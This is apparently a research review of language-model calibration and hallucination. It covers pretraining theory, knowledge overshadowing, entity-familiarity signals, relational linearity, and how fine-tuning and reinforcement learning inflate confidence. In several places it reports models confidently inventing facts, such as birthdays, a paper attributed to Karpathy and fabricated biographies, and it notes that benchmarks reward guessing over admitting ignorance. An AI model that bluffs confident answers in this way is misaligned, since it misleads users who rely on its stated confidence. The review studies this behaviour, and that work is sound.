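In most comparisons, models were better calibrated on familiar subjects, but they were sometimes overconfident when famous names were involved. Researchers have proposed mechanisms that could explain both results. Pretraining pushes a model towards well-calibrated probabilities, most strongly on subjects with a lot of text. But a model can give a common name instead of a rarer one that is correct, and recognising a name can lead it to answer when it hasn't learned the fact.

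### Honest probabilities

In pretraining, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often things occur. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, illustrate this with a base model that is 70% confident in a set of answers but gets only 60% of them right. If it lowered its confidence to 60% and raised the probabilities of the other answers in proportion, its average loss on those questions would change by

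0.6 × ln(0.7 / 0.6) − 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ −0.023

If a base model were overconfident about familiar subjects, lowering its confidence there would raise the loss slightly on the questions it gets right and reduce it by more on the ones it gets wrong. Training should make such a simple improvement, so a base model shouldn't stay overconfident in this way.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) makes a similar argument. It considers multiplying the probability of every response above a certain threshold by the same factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 100%. If the model gives those responses more total probability than their share of the training data, a factor slightly below 1 would lower the loss, and if it gives them less, a factor slightly above 1 would. A fully trained model should therefore have only a small gap between the two. But the argument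 covers only one threshold and averages over all subjects, so it is much weaker than a guarantee of low expected calibration error (ECE) in each subject.

Coverage matters because an improvement lowers the total loss in proportion to the amount of text it affects. If one subject makes up a thousandth of the training text and another a millionth, correcting the same overconfidence lowers the total loss a thousand times as much in the first. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore limit their prediction to questions that resemble a reasonably large part of the training data. The theory predicts a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on familiar subjects, the opposite of the hypothesis. It also predicts more confident errors on those subjects, as in the earlier example of a calibrated model.

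### Facts seen only once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next observation will be new as roughly the share of observations seen only once. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once. If questions concern people drawn from the same source, about a fifth of the questions will involve birthdays the model has never seen.

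Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on a base model's error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples and δ is the calibration error at the paper's threshold. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million examples, a fifth of which state a fact that appears only once, and no calibration error, the model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by always declining to answer, but then its probabilities would no longer match the training text.

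According to the theory, a model can make these errors without being confident. A calibrated model that knew nothing about someone's birthday would give each date a probability of about 0.3%. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each reply looked certain, but the differences between them showed that the model was guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students who bluff in exams by giving specific answers they have little confidence in.

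Models rarely make mistakes about facts that appear often in their training data, such as Einstein's birthday. More coverage of a fact should therefore raise confidence and accuracy together. The theory is less informative about obscure facts about famous people, because it treats each fact as independent of the others.

### When whole answers are calibrated

Accurate probabilities for single tokens don't guarantee that a model is calibrated about whole answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" begin differently but mean the same thing. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the 50 as the model's confidence.

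To become less confident in the answer "Paris", a model has to lower the probability of every way of saying it, starting with the first token. To do this, it needs to estimate, before it starts writing, how often it will end up answering "Paris". This estimate doesn't depend on which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They have only partial proofs that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, and that these adjustments are easy to learn for a model that can predict its own answers.

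Their experiments support the theory. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two collections of mathematics problems. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the others. When base models wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was usually right, but it often made up much less than 100% of the samples.

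Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA, even though SimpleQA's facts are much more obscure. This suggests that sparse training data doesn't inevitably cause the wide gaps between confidence and accuracy that other researchers found on hard questions. Those researchers mostly tested fine-tuned models and often used stated confidence. But Nakkiran and colleagues didn't sort the questions in each collection by coverage, so overconfidence about some entities could have cancelled out underconfidence about others.

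### How a famous name displaces the right one

A question often combines something common with a detail that changes the answer. A model can get such a question wrong by following the common part and neglecting the detail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this kind of error knowledge overshadowing. For example, when asked who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 wrongly named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws.

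To test whether an imbalance in training data causes such errors, they fine-tuned five models on invented facts. One question asked when Rickard Macleod conducted groundbreaking research in psychology, and the answer was 2028. The researchers assigned the dates at random, so the models couldn't already know them. They varied how many examples had a popular answer for each example with an unpopular one, from 10 to 100. Their measure was

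relative hallucination rate = H / R

H is how often a model gives the popular answer when the unpopular one is correct, and R is how often it gives the popular answer when that is correct. If a model gives the popular answer to 90% of the questions where it is right and 45% of those where it is wrong, the rate is 50%. These are the rates for questions about time:

| Model | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
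|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6% | 43.0% | 55.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-J-6B | 24.0% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 45.9% |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 23.1% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |

In every model, the popular answer displaced the right one more often as the imbalance grew. The same happened with questions about places, gender and negation. Llama-2-7B's rate of this error reached 100% when random strings of tokens replaced the sentences.

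Zhang and colleagues also conclude that larger models make more of these errors. The table fits that claim, but its models come from different families. The evidence from random strings is weaker within the Pythia family. The average error rate was 77.3% for the smallest model and 82.1% for the largest, but the smallest had the higher rate when the imbalance was greatest.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial data. They found that the error rate rises by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in the imbalance between a fact and its more frequent competitor. They argue that a model can get even a fact that isn't rare wrong if a competing fact is much more frequent. The length of the common part of the question also matters. GPT-4o correctly put the chance that a dead cat in Schrödinger's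 box is alive at zero, but put it at 50% when the question described the thought experiment at length. That is a single example, but it shows how a familiar set-up can lead a model to give the usual answer to an unusual question.

The right answer can still be recovered. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's answer probabilities with and without the neglected detail in the question, and favoured the answers that the detail made more likely. This raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on their time questions from 41.4% to 65.0% without further training.

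These experiments count wrong answers and don't measure confidence, but the mechanism implies that a model can also become overconfident. Suppose training includes 100 questions with a popular answer for every similar question with a different one, and the model ignores the detail that separates them. It gives the popular answer to all of them with 99% confidence. On questions in the same proportions as the training data, it is right 99% of the time and almost perfectly calibrated. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, it is still 99% confident but right only half the time.

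Knowledge overshadowing is therefore compatible with good calibration in pretraining, because a model can be calibrated on the questions people usually ask about a subject and very overconfident on unusual ones. The hypothesis would then hold for poorly covered facts in well-covered subjects, whether we measure confidence in wrong answers or compare the accuracy of answers given with the same confidence. Overshadowing could also explain why some models' wrong answers name more famous people or places than the right answers do.

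### Recognising a name

Models also have internal signals of whether they recognise an entity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for these signals in Gemma 2 using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at once.

The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for signals that were active for one group but not the other. The best signals separated known from unknown entities in all four categories. One was active for "Michael Jordan", and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

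Ferrando and colleagues found the signals in the base model and then changed them in the chat model, which sometimes declines to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing it made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the chat model to decline by using a signal already present in the base model.

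One of their tests comes closer to measuring confidence. They asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given entity, and measured how strongly it preferred "yes" to "no". The model preferred "yes" even for unknown entities, and strengthening the "known" signal slightly increased that preference. In that test, at least, making a name seem more familiar raised the model's confidence that it knew the entity.

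Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but signals for known entities suppress that refusal. It answered a question about Michael Jordan's sport but declined one about an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" signals, it answered that Batkin played chess.

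The same error can happen without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Its "known answer" signals were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them enough made it decline to answer. It also declined when asked about a less familiar researcher. This is the clearest example of a familiar name leading to an invented answer, but it is only one case. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts.

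### Familiarity as a matter of degree

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) measured a model's familiarity with an entity before the model began its answer. The main dataset had 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, grouped into ten bands by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell the most popular entities from the invented ones, and used the classifier's output as a familiarity score.

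In models adapted to Polish, more popular entities had higher internal scores, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. The scores in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 separated real entities from invented ones but hardly distinguished famous from obscure ones, with correlations of at most 0.11. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. More training text on a subject can therefore make a model's internal scores follow popularity more closely.

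Brzezinka then changed the signal in Gemma-4-12B, the only model in the main tests that ever declined. This experiment used 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones:

| Athletes | Direction of the change | Declined before | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | Less familiar | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure or invented | More familiar | 73% | 0% |

When Brzezinka made unfamiliar names seem familiar, the model fluently invented biographies for them. Random changes of the same size never made it refuse, and at high strengths they turned its output into nonsense. However, Brzezinka estimated the direction of the change from the same athletes used in the test, which could make the effect look stronger than it is. The change also applied while the model was writing, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model's natural response to a name controls its refusals in the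 same way.

Factors other than familiarity also influence refusals. In the main dataset, Gemma-4-12B declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never declined in 1,600 answers each, even though their internal activity distinguished real entities from invented ones well.

### A known name and an unknown fact

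A model can register that an entity exists without having any usable facts about it, as Brzezinka notes. Gemma-4-12B's familiarity score separated real entities from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.87. Yet the model gave answers about 149 real entities and was right most of the time about only 13 of them. Even for the most popular group of entities, only a quarter of its answers were correct.

If recognising a name makes a model more likely to answer, the hallucination rate should be higher for obscure facts about famous people than for equally obscure facts about people the model doesn't recognise. The overconfidence gap could still be smaller for famous people, because models have learned more about them. It is less certain that confidence in wrong answers also rises, because these studies mainly measured whether a model answered, and a model can answer a question while giving its answer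 a low probability.

Models may have other signals that partly predict whether their answers will be right. Ferrando and colleagues found one in the chat version of an earlier Gemma model. When the model didn't decline to answer, the signal was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

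The recognition signals also appear in base models. If a model can easily tell famous names from obscure ones and is too confident about the famous ones, lowering its confidence for those names would reduce its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues' reasoning implies that pretraining should make this correction. General overconfidence about famous names would then more likely come from fine-tuning, though overshadowing could still cause errors on details that the model fails to use.

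### Questions that invite a guess

Some questions are also easy to guess at even when the name in them is unfamiliar. A model can easily name a country for an unknown building, but naming the chief executive of an unknown company is harder. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the ease of guessing depends on how simply a model represents the relation between the two things, such as a building and its country.

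A model represents each entity as a long list of numbers. For some relations, one fixed formula comes close to turning the numbers for any subject, s, into those for the correct answer, o:

predicted answer = W × s + b

W is a table of numbers and b a list of numbers, and both stay the same for every subject. Lu and colleagues call such relations linear. They estimated W and b from some known pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, and tested them on others. Their linearity score is how much closer in direction the prediction is to the correct answer than the subject itself was:

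linearity = average of [cos(predicted answer, o) − cos(s, o)]

Cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The formula works for any subject, so it will also produce a plausible answer for a subject that doesn't exist.

To test this, the researchers wrote 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 relations and gave them to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States. The more linear a relation was, the more often models answered instead of declining, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84, so linearity accounted for about a third to 70% of the variation between relations. The correlation was 0.90 in a model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion.

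Among the questions about real subjects that models answered, accuracy was higher for more linear relations. Wrong answers on these relations were also more plausible, such as a real country instead of an invented name. On a more linear relation, a model could therefore have a smaller overconfidence gap for real subjects but hallucinate more often about unknown ones. Its errors would also be harder for a reader to spot.

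Lu and colleagues didn't measure the probability of the models' answers, and their evidence is correlational. Some relations have fewer possible answers, which makes guessing easier. Linearity still helped predict the models' behaviour after the researchers accounted for how concentrated the possible answers were, but they couldn't fully separate the two influences.

The link with training coverage is also indirect. Brzezinka cites earlier findings that linear representations track how often terms occur in pretraining. If so, common kinds of question may become easier to answer correctly, but also easier to guess at. Lu and colleagues didn't measure how often each relation appears in the models' training data. To test the connection, researchers could train models on the same number of facts about each subject, vary how many other subjects share the relation, and then ask about subjects that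 never appeared in training.

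## Does fine-tuning raise confidence most on what a model already knows?

Pretraining should correct general overconfidence about familiar subjects, but fine-tuning optimises for other things and could bring it back. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that base models were mostly well calibrated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. If fine-tuning raised confidence mainly on what a model already knew, it could make the model more overconfident about the subjects its training data covers best.

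### How post-training changes confidence

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 points but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. Using the chat format, which marks who wrote each message, added another 2.7 points to ECE.

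The same researchers found that the tuned models were more confident an answer was right when it was presented as their own, in the assistant's message, than when it appeared in the user's message. Average confidence was 15.8 points higher when measured by P(true), and 18.1 points higher when the models stated a percentage. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of these answers were wrong.

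*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of models' overconfidence to benchmarks. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is the better strategy. This incentive matters most on questions a model can't answer, since it would answer the others anyway.

Following one model through its training shows when the confidence appears. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 short factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and to three successive versions of it from an open project called Tülu 3. Supervised fine-tuning used sample replies, preference training used pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check. The table counts only answers with an average token probability of at least 95%:

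| Stage | Near-certain and right (share of questions) | Near-certain and wrong (share of questions) | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

A calibrated model would get no more than 5% of these near-certain answers wrong. The base model met that standard, but each later stage made such answers more common and less reliable.

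Huang and colleagues trace part of this to the loss used in direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training:

loss = −ln σ(β × Δ)

Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss keeps falling however large Δ becomes, so training always rewards a wider margin, whether or not the model knows the fact in question. Mistral-7B gave 1,630 near-certain wrong answers after one pass through the preference data and 2,409 after eight, while its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With a cap on the margin, it gave 1,559 after eight passes and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

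Some of the paper's numbers contradict each other. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after instruction tuning in one table, but rises on both sets of questions in another. Near-certain errors in Qwen3-8B increase 35-fold in one table and tenfold in another. All the tables show a large increase, but its exact size is uncertain.

Supervised fine-tuning sometimes improves calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) further trained Qwen3-4B, whose developers had already used reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on seven tasks reduced its average ECE from 16.3 to 3.4 points, while reinforcement learning and preference training on the same data made its confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, favours probabilities that match how often things occur in the training examples. But those examples came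 from the same tasks as the test and included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, so the improvement may not extend to other subjects.

### Training on known and unknown answers

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied existing knowledge most directly, in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. They first sorted multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA by whether Llama3-8B already knew the answers. They put each question in ten prompts, each with a different random set of four worked examples. A question counted as known if the model's most probable answer was right in all ten, and as unknown if the model never got it right, even when they sampled more answers with some randomness. They left out the questions in between.

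They then fine-tuned the model on six mixes of equal size, raising the share of known questions from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. Calibration got worse as that share grew, on OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and MathQA. Even replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made it worse. Accuracy followed no regular pattern.

When the model trained on known questions, its test accuracy levelled off by about step 200, but its confidence kept rising. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. This fits the way the loss works, because on known questions the model can lower the loss mainly by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right. Raising the probability of a right answer from 90% to 99%, for example, cuts the loss on it from 0.105 to 0.010.

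Training on known questions also raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, so that average confidence was above 85% for right and wrong answers alike. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after training on unknown questions, with an AUROC of 0.85 at step 600, compared with 0.77 after training on known questions. Wang and colleagues found the same effect on calibration in three other models with up to 13 billion parameters, on open-ended medical questions, and when they updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set.

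However, the label "unknown" may be misleading. A model guessing independently among four options would get at least one of ten attempts right 94% of the time. Llama3-8B must therefore have consistently favored a wrong answer on most of the questions it never got right. Training on these questions corrects mistakes, which could lower confidence more than teaching the model facts about which it favored no answer.

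The study also varies the training data but keeps the test questions the same. So it shows that training a model on answers it already knows makes it more overconfident in general, but not that the model is worse calibrated on familiar subjects.

### Deleting known items or restraining confidence in them

Even if known items cause the overconfidence, removing them from the training data may not fix it. When Wang and colleagues deleted 25% of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA, although accuracy improved consistently. They suggest that the best proportion differs between datasets. Deletion also shrinks the training set as well as changing the balance of known and unknown items, whereas the six mixes were all the same size.

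Their remedy, CogCalib, keeps every item but adds a penalty for confidence on the known ones:

loss = L_CE + I × α × L_cal

L_CE is the ordinary loss, L_cal is the penalty and α sets the penalty's strength. I is 1 when the model already gives the right answer a high enough probability, meaning that the answer's negative log-probability is at or below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The researchers reset this threshold during training to the value that best distinguished right from wrong answers on a separate set of questions. This quick check sorted known from unknown items with about 99% accuracy on multiple-choice tasks and about 84% on open-ended ones.

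They tried three penalties. One was label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% for the right answer with a slightly lower one:

target = (1 − ε) × (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others) + ε / K

K is the number of possible answers and ε is the amount of smoothing. With four answers and ε at 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the right answer and 2.5% for each of the others, so approaching certainty no longer lowers the loss. The second penalty limits how far the top answer's score can exceed the others, and the third favours more evenly spread probabilities.

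CogCalib reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and by 65% on multiple-choice tasks. On OpenBookQA, the version with label smoothing lowered ECE from 11.2 to 2.5 points, and accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. Applying the penalty to every item, or to the same number of items chosen at random, reduced accuracy.

That comparison supports treating known and unknown items differently. But the set of items CogCalib treats as known changes during training. Once the model has learned an unknown item well enough, that item also falls below the threshold and receives the penalty. The method therefore restrains confidence in facts learned during fine-tuning as well as facts the model already knew.

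### Languages missing from the training examples

If fine-tuning raised confidence only where a model had plenty of knowledge, languages with little training text should be largely unaffected. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* found otherwise. The study trained three base models on two collections of instructions in high-resource languages, OpenHermes and the Tülu 3 mixture, and tested them on translated versions of MMLU. These are the average ECEs, in points, on the version with 42 languages:

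| Model | Base | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tülu 3 | Tülu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 3.8 |

Average accuracy rose by only 0.8 to 4.6 points. In Yoruba, which was absent from the instructions, confidence rose and accuracy didn't change. This shows that confidence can rise even in a language that the model handles poorly and wasn't fine-tuned on. It doesn't prove that confidence rose on unknown facts, because the models could have learned many of the answers from text in other languages.

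Label smoothing lowered average ECE in all 12 comparisons across the two tests and never reduced average accuracy by more than 0.2 points. It needed no examples in the low-resource languages. In one exception to the general pattern, calibration improved after ordinary instruction tuning. Mistral 7B's ECE fell from 15.0 points to about 13 on the other test, which had up to ten options per question, while its accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points. Du and colleagues also found no consistent increase in overconfidence outside English in their fine-tuning experiments.

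### A medical model and medical jargon

Specialised training might inflate a model's confidence within its specialty. The earlier comparisons in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* and *Fact or Guesswork?* gave conflicting results for medical models, and both used models from different families. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared two more closely related models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraMedical, which is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on medical data.

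The first test had 1,495 multiple-choice questions, each with five possible definitions of a medical term. The general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%. In the second test, the models judged whether each of 2,990 terms in extracts from patients' records was jargon that a layperson was unlikely to understand. The general model got 58.8% right and the medical one 53.1%.

The general model was better calibrated on both tests. UltraMedical was right less often at high confidence levels, a sign of overconfidence. The two models had such similar accuracy on the definitions that difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole difference in calibration. However, Keng and Sun show calibration only in plots, without ECE figures.

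On the second test, UltraMedical was wrong on 368 terms that the general model got right. In 367 of those cases it called an ordinary term, such as "tablet" or "addiction", jargon. Keng and Sun broke down each model's output into contributions from its internal components. They found that both models relied on much the same components, but UltraMedical gave more weight to a few that favoured the answer "jargon". Learning new weights for the components raised UltraMedical's accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%, mostly by making it call fewer ordinary terms jargon.

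This is the best evidence here that specialisation can make a model overconfident in its own field, because it compares a model before and after specialisation, which the study of specialised code models did not do. But it covers only one pair of models, and Keng and Sun acknowledge that UltraMedical's particular data and training procedure could be responsible. They also didn't compare the two models' calibration outside medicine, so UltraMedical might have become just as overconfident about law or geography.

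### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to the reward:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence the model states. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average and stating 100% scores 0.20. A model that states its true probability p of being right scores p² on average, so it also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

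They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. On HotpotQA, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered ECE from 53 to 37 points, and the new reward lowered it to 3 with almost the same accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning). On six other question sets, ordinary reinforcement learning raised ECE from 40 to 46 points, while the new reward lowered it to 21.

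Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a similar difference between trained and untrained subjects when they used ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table gives accuracy before the slash and ECE in points after it:

| Model | Maths before | Maths after | Other questions before | Other questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2% / 54 | 56.9% / 40 | 43.5% / 49 | 47.6% / 50 |
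| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% / 42 | 66.6% / 32 | 51.4% / 34 | 47.2% / 48 |
| Llama-8B | 33.2% / 63 | 59.5% / 35 | 46.0% / 44 | 40.5% / 53 |

On mathematics, the upper limit on mean confidence (accuracy plus ECE) was already 95% to 98% before training and hardly changed, so calibration improved because accuracy rose. On other questions, the limit rose by 3 to 10 points, and two of the models became less accurate. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence equalled this limit, and training on mathematics raised it mainly on questions outside mathematics.

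Lee and Lee's own method has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and any mismatch between the two confidences when the answer was right. On the other questions, this reduced ECE to between 16 and 19 points. Accuracy on mathematics stayed within 3 points of that from ordinary reinforcement learning. All these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so much larger ones may respond differently to the training.

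Rewarding calibration can cause other problems. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three such methods, including the one by Damani and colleagues, improved ECE during training but lowered AUROC. The models tried few different confidence values for each question, which left few alternatives for training to reinforce. Fine-tuning the models beforehand to use a wider range of values improved both measures. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), poorly designed rewards can also reduce accuracy, mostly on harder questions.

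It also matters whether researchers measure confidence before or after the model reasons. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it reasoned, but that its confidence after reasoning was the most useful for picking out reliable answers.

### Where the extra confidence goes

Fine-tuning seems to raise confidence broadly, with no clear preference for familiar subjects. Wang and colleagues' results after ordinary fine-tuning on OpenBookQA show how uniform confidence can become. They also tested Llama3-8B on other science questions and on four groups of subjects from MMLU:

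| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 11.2 points | 96% |
| ARC-Easy | 84.1% | 13.5 points | 98% |
| Culture | 79.5% | 17.6 points | 97% |
| Business | 79.2% | 18.4 points | 98% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.1% | 18.0 points | 97% |
| History | 77.6% | 19.2 points | 97% |
| Psychology | 73.5% | 23.4 points | 97% |

The limit on mean confidence hardly varies across the tests, while accuracy varies by 11 points. The model was best calibrated on the material it had trained on and worst on psychology, where it made the most mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same pattern, with limits of 98% to 99%. Both models seem nearly certain on every test after fine-tuning, but we can't tell how much their confidence rose on each one without knowing what it was before.

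Fine-tuning a model on answers it already knows seems to raise its confidence more than fine-tuning it on answers it doesn't know. The increase also extends to questions outside the fine-tuning data. Since fine-tuning data often overlaps with what a model learned in pretraining, this could help explain why fine-tuned models are overconfident in general.

Fine-tuning may even worsen calibration more in less knowledgeable models. In each of the three families that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, post-training and the chat format together raised ECE about twice as much or more in the smaller, less accurate model. For instance, ECE rose 36 points in Gemma 3 4B and 14 in Gemma 3 27B.

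Huang and colleagues come closest to measuring how the effect varies with familiarity. They grouped questions by the monthly Wikipedia page views of the entity in the question, and found that near-certain errors after post-training were most common for entities with 10 to 10,000 views, not for the most famous ones. This counts against the idea that post-training raises confidence most on familiar subjects. But the share of questions with a near-certain error depends on how often a model is wrong as well as how sure it is when wrong, and models make more mistakes about obscure entities. Comparing the share of errors that were near-certain in each popularity group, before and after post-training, would separate the change in confidence from the difference in error rates.
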